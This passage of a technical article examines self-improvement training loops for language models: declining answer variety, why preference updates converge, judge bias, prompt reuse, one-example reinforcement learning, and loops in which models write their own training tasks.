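| Commonsense questions | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| MATH | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Python problems | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Accuracy generally levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. Meanwhile, in all three loops, Mistral's solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations, among both correct and incorrect solutions. Wu, Li and Liu call the combination of higher accuracy and declines in other abilities "self-improvement reversal".

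Part of the measured decline could be an artefact of the number of solutions compared. The wording measure divides the number of distinct phrases by the total number of phrases, and that ratio tends to fall as a set of texts grows. The set of correct solutions grows as accuracy rises, which could lower its score. But variety also fell among the incorrect solutions, even though that set shrinks. The semantic measure averages over pairs, so set size doesn't affect it in this way.

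The evidence on unfamiliar problems is less consistent. Wu, Li and Liu trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy fell in the fine-tuning and alternating loops but rose in the DPO loop. The relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened, so they argue that the DPO gain came from easy problems at the expense of hard ones. But the relative gap can widen even when accuracy improves at both levels. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on the easiest problems and from 20% to 21% on the hardest, the gap grows from 67% to 70%.

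They also suggest that lost variety may have caused the poorer generalization, but the two did not occur together in their largest model. Over five rounds of the alternating loop, Llama-2-70B's solutions became less varied while its accuracy on the unfamiliar problems rose.

A longer run from 2026 shows that falling variety isn't a reliable warning sign either. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round mathematics loop, accuracy peaked in round 4 and then declined, but token entropy and two measures of wording fluctuated without signalling the decline. All three measures could miss solutions that use the same method in different words.

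Both studies used mathematics or other checkable tasks. The evidence from chat loops is more indirect. Shen and colleagues found that the winning and losing answers in a pair were much more alike when the model had written both, but that comparison doesn't show how variety changes from round to round.

### How much is lost before the loop begins

A loop usually starts from a model that has already been through other training, so low variety in the answers may come from an earlier stage. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared stages in 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained to summarize posts or follow instructions. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF substantially reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and, on some measures, among answers to different prompts. RLHF also improved performance on unfamiliar inputs, even though its answers were less varied.

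Karouzos and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The Think models learned to write out their reasoning from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned to answer directly from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

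| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of variety came from imitating external responses. The RL-Zero models, which were trained on their own responses with reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of the base model's variety, so training a model on its own responses doesn't have to narrow it much. But the RL-Zero models were also much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with 93% for Think, so they may have kept their variety partly because training changed them less.

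DPO removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left. The harm DPO appears to do can therefore depend on the model it starts from. The results also suggest that lost variety can return. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, probably because the fine-tuning examples came from more sources.

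Each stage ran only once, so these results don't measure what a repeated loop would do. They do suggest that a loop starting from a finished chat model, as SPPO did, begins after most of the original variety has gone. Comparing the loop's last round with the base model would then overstate how much variety the loop removed.

### Similarity between different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer the same request. In its best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the paper reports that the responses fall into two clusters.

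*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that description. It examines the same example in several ways, including labelling what each response compared time to, and finds that the responses didn't collapse into two clusters. It also objects to the baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. The paper attributes much of the reported similarity to this effect, though some remained, and leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

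Agreement between two models is weak evidence about the effects of self-training, because both can have learned from the same web pages, or one from the other's answers. To isolate the effect of a loop, researchers would have to compare one model before and after training, with the same prompts and sampling settings.

The two sides also disagree about whether users can get the variety back. *Artificial Hivemind* calls for solutions at the training stage. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made when the model answers aren't enough, but the change they tested was switching off the Think models' written reasoning, which brought back almost no variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured variety. Some of the missing answers may therefore still be in the model but less likely to appear without a suitable prompt.

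### Why answers converge

The simplest cause of lost variety is the reward. Under the KL-penalized objective, two answers keep their relative odds if they get the same score, but judges rarely give exact ties. With $\beta=0.1$, a score difference of 0.1 turns an even split between two toasts into 73 to 27 after one round and 95 to 5 after three. A reader might not notice the difference in quality, and the judge might reverse the order if it scored the toasts again.

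The RL-Zero models provide some evidence that the type of reward affects variety. Those rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. A format rule allows almost any content, so it restricts answers less than a test that only working programs pass.

Repetition adds a second cause, because each round samples from a model that the previous round may have narrowed. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this with a version of the IPO update:

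$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\exp\big(\eta\,\mathbb{P}(y\succ\mu_t)\big),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{off}}$$

The current policy, $\pi_t$, answers a single prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed original model. The number $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the current policy. The answers in each comparison come from $\mu_t$, a mixture of the current policy, with share $\lambda$, and a fixed outside source, $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The step size is $\eta$. SPPO's ideal update sets both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to one.

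Their main result on lost variety assumes that the judge ranks the answers consistently and prefers the higher of two answers more strongly the further apart they are in the ranking. If $\alpha=1$, the policy's entropy falls in every round from some point on, and all the probability ends up on the top answer. If $\alpha$ is below one, the policy stops short of this, but it can come arbitrarily close when $\eta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ is large.

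If two toasts, A and B, start equally likely and the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, A's win rate is always 20 points above B's, whatever mixture the opponents come from. With $\eta=1$, each round adds 0.2 to the logarithm of A's odds. If $\alpha=1$, A reaches 65% after three rounds and 98% after 20. If the 70% means that 30% of people would rather have B, the loop ends up rarely producing the toast they prefer.

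A fixed reference limits this drift. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ in the update shows that, when $\alpha$ is below one, the policy can settle only at the point that one update from the original model would reach with step size $\eta/(1-\alpha)$. For the two toasts, A settles at 88% when $\alpha=0.9$ and at 55% when $\alpha=0$.

Sampling from the current policy can also increase the best answer's advantage over the second-best as poor answers disappear from the samples. This happens with SPPO's changing reward, and Chen, He and colleagues prove that it happens for a broad class of preferences.

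They tested the theory by simulating the update on sets of four responses with human ratings. In 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking, entropy fell close to zero as $\alpha$ or the product $\eta\lambda$ increased. In 118 sets with circular preferences, stronger updates tended to make the policy oscillate. They report similar behaviour for DPO. But the simulation treats the responses as four separate options, while a language model shares parameters across prompts and sees only a few samples. The simulation shows where the update leads, but not how many rounds a chat model would need to reach that point.

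A third possible cause lies in human judgments. According to the typicality-bias account, which dates from 2025, people who compare answers favour familiar text even when it is no better. A judge trained on their choices would inherit the preference. One way to write its score is as true quality $q$ plus a bonus for text that the original model already found likely:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

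Putting this into the optimum raises the original probabilities to the power $1+a/\beta$. If a familiar toast starts out twice as likely as an equally good fresh one and $a=\beta$, the odds become 4 to 1 after one round. If later rounds use the same judge, the odds are 16 to 1 after three. When $\beta$ is small, even a slight preference for familiar answers is enough to shift the odds this much.

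This account can't explain all of the loss. In the Think models, most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference comparisons. On GSM8K, where an answer key set the reward, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The account is more relevant to a judge such as PairRM, whose training data include many human comparisons.

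### Keeping variety, and what it costs

One remedy changes which answers become training pairs. In 2025 Jack Lanchantin, Angelica Chen and others proposed Diverse Preference Optimization, which picks a rare answer among the good ones as the winner and a common answer among the poor ones as the loser. Suppose five toasts score 9.0, 8.8, 8.5, 4 and 3, and anything above 8 counts as good. An ordinary loop picks the 9.0 as the winner. If the 8.5 is the most unusual of the top three, this method picks it instead and gives up half a point. Lowering the threshold would bring in more unusual answers, but with lower scores.

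The method still relies on the judge, since an answer may be rare because it is wrong. It should also work better early in a loop, while the samples still vary.

Another approach rewards the model directly for variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the usual reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, this increased output variety by an average of 18% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% for a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with standard RLHF. The paper reports a favourable balance between variety and quality. In principle, the weight on novelty determines how much quality the model can give up for variety. If one unit of novelty adds half a point to the reward, an answer that is one unit more novel can score less than half a point lower on the usual reward and still get a higher total.

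On general instructions, the curiosity-driven models produced more varied wording than the supervised model they started from. The Olmo results are a reason for caution about that finding, since answers can vary in wording while their ideas become more alike.

A stronger KL penalty also keeps answers more varied but lowers the average score, and it doesn't require measuring variety. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and score 1 and 0.5, training with $\beta=0.1$ gives the better one 99% of the probability. With $\beta=1$ it gets only 62%, and the average score drops from nearly 1 to 0.81. The penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model already has. If the reference gives one answer 95% of the time, a model that stays close to it will also give mostly that answer.

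In practice the effect of the penalty is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues trained their RLHF models with a penalty, and the models still lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a penalty can partly undo the narrowing from DPO, but their evidence is mixed. The same penalty-free method added a little variety to Think and removed a little from Instruct. They also recommend drawing fine-tuning examples from more models. This could give a loop a more varied starting point, but it would mean training on responses the model didn't write.

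### When less variety is a loss

For factual questions, less varied answers can be the goal of training. If a model used to give three dates for a battle and now gives only the correct one, it has lost only wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this kind of loss from narrowing among correct answers. For example, if semantic distance falls by 0.15 among all answers but by 0.06 among the correct ones, 40% of the drop is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

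By this measure, real narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the drop in variety on one set of programming problems and 38% on another. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints. Whether a drop in variety is mostly useful or mostly a loss can therefore depend on the task.

Less variety among correct answers matters if a user samples several answers to the same question. On algebra problems, two Olmo models had about the same single-answer accuracy, 49%, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking a majority vote over 16 samples raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%. But on questions designed to expose common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the samples tended to agree on the misconception.

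Creative writing has no single right answer to converge on. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who reads one story is therefore better off, but when thousands of people ask for stories, they get versions of the same few. This loss of variety may matter more on contested political or moral questions, where a narrow set of answers can leave out views that many people hold.

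A loop needs varied answers to learn from, even if no user needs variety. Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of two ways, each half the time. Five samples will include both ways 94% of the time, so the judge nearly always has two different answers to compare. If training raises the share of one way to 95%, five samples will include both only 23% of the time. The rest of the time, the pairs are nearly identical, which weakens the learning signal, as happened in the self-rewarding loops.

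## What a fixed set of prompts can teach

A loop's prompts determine what the model practises, and most chat loops draw them from one fixed collection. Once the model answers a prompt equally well every time, the judge has no better answer to pick. The model can also overfit, improving on the training prompts but not on new ones. If the collection leaves out a kind of request, such as condolence letters, the model gets better at it only if what it learns from other requests carries over.

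### When every answer gets the same score

Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. If all five samples get the same mark, the loop has no winner and loser to train on. The probability of this is

$$p^5+(1-p)^5$$

The table applies the formula to a round of 20,000 prompts that are all equally hard for the model.

| Chance of a right answer | No contrast, 5 samples | Usable prompts, 5 samples | No contrast, 32 samples |
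|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 18,750 | almost never |
| 80% | 33% | 13,440 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 4,500 | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 980 | 72% |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, the same number of samples yields about one nineteenth as many pairs of right and wrong answers. Drawing more samples per prompt helps, but the number needed grows quickly. An even chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer to a prompt takes about 14 samples at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%.

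The formula gives the same figures for very hard prompts. At 1% accuracy, all five answers are wrong 95% of the time. But the remaining 980 prompts are more useful here, because each has a rare correct answer that training can make more common.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, so a fixed set loses its value gradually. The model stops learning from easy prompts as it becomes able to solve harder ones. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 models on their own correct solutions and found the largest gains on problems the models had initially solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

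A judge that gives graded scores almost never produces an exact tie, so every prompt keeps supplying a pair. The question is how much of the difference in scores still reflects quality. If the judge's errors are independent of quality, that share is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread in quality among the answers to a prompt and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the judge's errors. When the two are equal, half of the variation in scores is real. If training makes the answers more alike and cuts the spread in quality to a third, the share falls to 10%. The loop still gets 20,000 pairs per round, but the rankings are now mostly errors, and any consistent bias in the judge has more influence.

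S-SPPO sets smaller training targets for near-identical answers, which brings back part of the problem with right-or-wrong scoring, because the model again learns almost nothing from a prompt whose answers are all alike. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shrinking too many targets can leave the model with too little signal to distinguish different answers.

### Using each prompt once

Wu and colleagues said they divided SPPO's 60,000 prompts among its three rounds to avoid overfitting. They took the split from Snorkel AI's earlier loop. Their learning-rate schedule allowed for 18 passes through the prompts in each round, but they carried forward the model from the end of the first pass, so each prompt contributed to training only once. They reported no comparison with a loop that reused its prompts, so their results don't show whether avoiding reuse was necessary.

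*Beyond Human Data* reused the same problems in every round. Each time, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers kept up to ten correct solutions per problem and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. The resulting model wrote the solutions for the next round. Accuracy rose steadily on the training problems but not on new ones. In mathematics, test accuracy improved little after the first round, with the larger model going from 41.0% in the second round to 41.9% in the third. In programming, test accuracy fell in the second round.

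The researchers suspected overfitting, because the programming set was only about a third as large as the mathematics set. The sets also differed in subject and in how the researchers checked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Reusing the same problems over several rounds had some benefit in mathematics, where a single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, slightly less than two or three ordinary rounds.

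Restarting each round from the pretrained model also mattered. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, accuracy on the programming set was similar, but accuracy on a separate set of Python problems was substantially lower. SPPO also continues from the previous round's model, so reusing prompts might be riskier with SPPO than with the original 2023 method, ReST-EM.

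### Fewer prompts, more repeats

To separate the effect of the number of prompts from that of the amount of training, researchers have to hold one fixed while they change the other. *EvoLM* (2025) increased the number of reinforcement-learning examples for a small model while keeping eight passes through the data. Performance dropped sharply at 350,000 and 400,000 examples because the model's responses had grown too long for its context window. Since more examples also meant more training, the drop doesn't show that the additional examples were harmful.

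Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran a better-controlled comparison with Qwen2.5 models and mathematics problems. They fixed the total number of problems used in training, counting repeats, and varied how many different problems made up that total. With a total of 50,000, for example, 25 repeats would mean 2,000 different problems, and 100 repeats would mean 500. The smaller sets kept the same mix of difficulties, and training always moved from easier to harder problems. Error on new problems did not increase significantly with up to 25 repeats, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100 repeats.

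This suggests that the three-way split in SPPO may have been more cautious than necessary. If each of the 60,000 prompts were used 25 times, they would last for 75 rounds of the same size. But the figure of 25 comes from mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, and reusing chat prompts could also let the judge's biases build up further.

Repetition may do less damage in a loop than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model writes new answers each time it sees a prompt. Repetition can even help when the training text stays the same. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fixed the number of training updates and found that more passes over fewer worked solutions gave better results than fewer passes over more solutions.

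### Training on one mathematics problem

In the most extreme test, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, on a single prompt, a problem about the force of wind on a sail (*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, 2025). To solve it, the model had to find a constant in a formula and then take the cube root of 2,048. At each training step, the model generated eight solutions for each of 128 copies of the problem and received a reward of 1 for each solution that matched the listed answer.

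The table compares this training with several controls. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the last column shows the average score on MATH500 and five other mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem, reward for the listed answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Sail problem, reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
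| Only the cube root from the sail problem | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| No reward, only encouragement to vary the output | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| No training, but the solved sail problem shown as an example | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| 1,209 problems, including the sail problem | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| The same 1,209 problems, 90% with random wrong answers | 67.8% | 31.2% |

Training on one problem worked almost as well as training on 1,209. Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoints with the best test results, which somewhat inflates all the trained models' scores but can't explain a 37-point gain. Most of the other problems they tried individually also raised MATH500 accuracy by about 30 points or more, so the first wasn't an unusually lucky choice. The smallest gains came from a problem that was too hard and one whose listed answer was wrong, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

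The controls show that much of the gain had little to do with solving problems correctly. A reward for giving any readable final answer produced four fifths of the improvement on MATH500 and two thirds of the improvement in the average score. The untrained model often failed to put its answer in the required form, and about 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repeated text. Training on almost any problem could teach it to avoid both faults. Rewarding the listed answer added another 5.8 points to the average, and this additional gain is a better estimate of what the model learned about reasoning than the total gain.

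Training on the full sail problem also worked better than training on the cube root alone, even though the model's answers varied most on the cube root step. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full problem led the model to practise several steps of reasoning instead of just a calculation.

The model didn't need to learn a new fact from the problem. Before training, it already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts, which is closer to the correct value than the listed answer of 12.8. Training with 12.7 as the listed answer worked about as well. Replacing it with 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, lowered the best MATH500 score from 74.8% to 57.0%. An absurdly large number lowered the score less, to 64.4%, because the model never guessed that number and so was never rewarded for it.

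Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the test average rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. The no-contrast calculation helps explain why. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups of eight solutions contain both right and wrong answers, so about ten of the 128 groups in each step still provide a signal. The training method, GRPO, also divides rewards by their spread within the group, so a single wrong solution among eight gets a penalty about two and a half times as large as a wrong solution in an even split. A term in the loss that rewarded varied output kept the model making some mistakes. Without that term, progress largely stopped around step 150.

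The model eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million solutions. Its answers to the sail problem became a mixture of correct working and multilingual gibberish, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

The model improved at geometry and number theory after training on a problem about wind, which involves neither. The most plausible explanation is that the model already had the knowledge, the prompt gave it an occasion to use it, and training rewarded attempts that reached an answer. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports a similar effect across subjects. Training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and an artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better still.

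How much training can elicit depends on the starting model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model, improved from an average of 17.5% to only 19.0% with the sail problem, and to 19.8% with all 1,209 problems. A model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen. Chat loops usually start from finished models, so they are unlikely to gain 37 points from one prompt.

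### Which prompts, and for which judge

If a few prompts can be enough, the choice of prompts might matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues ranked the 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier training run. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems and 42.8% for the full set. The ranking fits the contrast calculation, since a problem on which accuracy changes a lot must spend some time between never solved and always solved. But producing the ranking required a training run on the full set.

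*Beyond Prompt Count* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) found less benefit from selection. It examined on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. This isn't self-improvement in the same sense, because the teacher supplies much more outside information than a judge that only ranks answers. The study is still useful because it varied the prompts while the student wrote all the responses.

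Training a 4-billion-parameter student on 3,840 sampled answers to one mathematics prompt brought it to 44.7% on competition problems, compared with 46.8% when each answer came from a different prompt. But single prompts were unreliable. In programming, the student started at 53.3% and ended between 50.0% and 61.4%, depending on the prompt. Targeted selection didn't consistently beat random sampling, so a modest random set may be safer than searching for the ideal prompt.

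The source of the prompts made a large difference. In one comparison, a model trained on 48 prompts from a collection of harder mathematics problems scored 42.8%, while one trained on 48 grade-school problems scored 31.1%. The harder problems led to longer answers, but a similar gap remained when both runs used about the same number of training tokens.

The best source of prompts also depended on the teacher. With a teacher trained in mathematics, the student scored 46.5% on mathematics tests when trained on mathematics prompts and 30.9% when trained on programming prompts. With a teacher trained in programming, the order reversed, to 24.8% and 34.1% on the same tests. The student and both prompt sets were the same throughout. For a chat loop, this suggests that a prompt is useful only if the judge can distinguish good answers to it from bad ones. If PairRM can't recognize good programming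 advice, adding programming prompts may only produce more pairs with unreliable labels.

### What prompts bring in without answers

Prompts provide outside information even when nobody supplies an answer. A collection of prompts shows which topics people ask about, how often they ask, and which formats they want, such as a table or a three-line message. Because training averages over the prompts, a topic that makes up 1% of them gets about 1% of the training. The collection also sets the difficulty, which determines how often the judge will find a difference in quality between the model's answers.

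Individual prompts can also describe a good answer. If someone asks for a wedding toast of under a minute for a brother who hates attention, the judge has a reason to mark down a long, sentimental one. A model practising on the bare request "write a wedding toast" would get no such guidance. The preference for a short toast comes from the person who wrote the prompt, even though the model writes the whole answer.

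Removing human-written answers from a dataset doesn't remove all the human input. The sail problem shows that a model can improve with very little of it. Learning which toast suits a particular brother is different, because there may be no general habit that works for every family.

### Requests that never appear

Training on a fixed set of prompts can improve a model's performance on tasks outside the set, but the results are hard to predict. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved accuracy on new mathematics problems from grade-school to competition level. It helped only marginally in programming and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

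In one set of runs in *Beyond Prompt Count*, the student started from a finished 4-billion-parameter model, and its teacher was the same model after further training in several areas. Each run used 48 prompts. The instruction test checks whether the model follows requirements for the form of its answer, and the tool test checks whether it calls outside functions correctly.

| Training prompts | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Instructions | Tools |
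|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 45.5% | 27.9% | 30.4% | 63.9% |
| Mathematics | 48.3% | 47.4% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
| Programming | 48.5% | 61.8% | 31.9% | 28.7% | 66.5% |
| Instructions | 41.5% | 46.5% | 22.1% | 42.6% | 53.3% |
| Five areas mixed | 47.6% | 55.2% | 31.1% | 36.8% | 69.6% |

Programming prompts, unexpectedly, helped most with science questions. Only the sets that contained instruction prompts improved the instruction score, and training on those prompts alone made programming and tool use worse. The mixed set improved every score without adding any prompts, but it helped science less than programming prompts alone did, and instructions less than instruction prompts alone did. Variety in a fixed set therefore protects against neglecting an area, but makes the gains in each somewhat smaller.

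The poor transfer between mathematics and instruction following, in both directions, matters for chat models because following instructions is closer to ordinary chat than mathematics is. A chat model trained in a loop mostly on factual questions might get better at answering them while the letters it writes stay the same or get worse, and a test with few letter-writing prompts would not show this.

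### A direct test for chat

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of prompts in a long chat loop that learns from preferences. Most used right-or-wrong rewards or a teacher, and the chat loops that used PairRM stopped after three rounds without testing the effect of reusing prompts.

A direct test could run SPPO for 12 rounds with 20,000 prompt uses per round, drawing on 600, 6,000 or 60,000 different prompts. Each prompt would then appear 400, 40 or 4 times in total. The three sets should have the same mix of topics and difficulty and leave out the same kind of request, such as letters. Each set would be used for three runs, all with the same starting model, judge, number of samples and number of updates. At SPPO's 66 minutes per round for Llama-3-8B, the nine runs would take about five days on one machine with eight H100 processors.

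After each round, people would rate answers to training prompts, to new prompts of the same kinds, and to requests for letters. If overfitting were the main limit, the runs with 600 prompts would keep improving on those prompts while getting worse on new ones, and the runs with 60,000 would take longer to get worse. If the judge's bias were the main limit, human ratings would fall at about the same point for all three sizes while PairRM's scores kept rising. If the prompts had stopped providing useful contrast between answers, the ratings would level off, and switching to harder prompts should raise them again. The ratings of the letters would show how far the improvement extended to other kinds of requests.

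## Can the model write its own new prompts?

When a loop runs out of prompts, the model could write new ones itself. But in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, a fixed copy of another model wrote the new prompts. Researchers have since built loops in which the model being trained writes both the tasks and the answers, and some describe these loops as needing no data. Every such loop still needs a way to decide which tasks are worth training on and which answers are good.

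### A proposer and a solver

The model plays two roles. As the proposer it writes a task, and as the solver it attempts that task several times. The roles can share one set of parameters and differ only in their instructions, or they can start as separate copies of the same model. The solver earns rewards for good answers and the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, a common reward for the proposer, according to *CompassPlay* (2026), is

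$$r=1-s\qquad\text{for } 0<s<1$$

A task typically earns no reward if the solver always or never solves it, because it provides no contrast between right and wrong answers. A fixed prompt set gradually becomes less useful for the same reason.

As written, this formula gives higher rewards for hard tasks than for middling ones. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved four times earns 0.5. But the solver will often fail every attempt at a very hard task, and then the proposer earns nothing. If the solver's chance of success is $p$ and it makes $k$ attempts, the proposer's average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^k$. With eight attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 26%. Other systems target 50%, where right and wrong answers are most evenly mixed.

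Difficulty is only a rough guide to whether a task is useful. Suppose the proposer asks how many days are between Monday and Friday. The solver might answer three half the time and four the other half, depending on how it reads "between". A reward that peaks at 50% would be highest for this task, although practice couldn't settle which answer is right.

### New prompts for chat

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynPO, a method in which a chat model writes its own prompts from keywords. The researchers started with 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. They took two keywords from each prompt, added an unrelated one from another prompt, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the original prompt and answer. The fine-tuned model then wrote 50,000 new prompts per round, each from three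 keywords in a paragraph of web text. In a sample of 1,000, the new prompts were less similar to one another than those in UltraFeedback.

In each round, Dong and colleagues trained a copy of the starting model as an "improver" to turn the current policy's answers to the original prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The improver then rewrote the policy's answers to the new prompts. Each rewritten answer was used as the winner in a pair, with the starting model's answer as the loser. A separate scoring model removed pairs whose scores were too close. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

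| Round | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 24.1% | 28.6% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 22.8% | 32.1% | 31.4% |

These gains are large partly because the starting models were weak, and they weren't steady: Arena-Hard scores fell in the fourth round. A loop that used the same scoring models to pick the best and worst of five sampled answers reached only 11.6% and 14.2% on AlpacaEval after four rounds, so the scoring models alone don't explain SynPO's results. GPT-4 Turbo's answers probably explain more, since the improver learned from them what a good answer looks like. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the new prompts.

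Eva, a method from *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), rewrites existing prompts instead. Before each round, it estimates how informative each prompt is for the current model, samples prompts in proportion to that estimate, and rewrites them into new ones. The model answers the new prompts, a reward source scores the answers, and an ordinary method such as DPO trains the model. This focuses training on prompts the model can still learn from, but it needs an initial set of prompts and a source of rewards.

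### Loops that start without a dataset

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the initial prompts by having one model propose and solve three kinds of problem based on short Python programs. If a program doubles a number and adds one, the solver may have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 11, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

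A Python executor provides an outside check by running each proposed program twice and rejecting any that fail or give different outputs. The output of each accepted program then serves as the answer key. Each training step is a small round in which the model proposes tasks, tries to solve them and is updated. On tasks like those in training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept improving beyond 200 steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off. Average scores on separate programming and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion.

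Starting from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero reached 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on human-curated problems but started from the general version. Starting from the general version, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8%, between two models trained on curated mathematics problems, which scored 46.3% and 48.6%. Self-written tasks were therefore about as useful as curated ones, which is impressive, but this comparison doesn't support the claim that they were better.

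*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without the executor. Its proposer writes 8,000 math questions in each round, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. The loop keeps a question if three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and trains the solver to give the label as its answer. The proposer's reward is highest when half the answers match, and is reduced for questions that resemble others in the batch.

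The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after each round of 15 solver training steps.

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

The largest model gained 5.5 points in the first round and only one more point over the next two rounds, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models go longer before they decline, though the differences near the peaks are small. Training the proposer helped, since questions from an untrained proposer brought the 4-billion-parameter model to only 45.0%.

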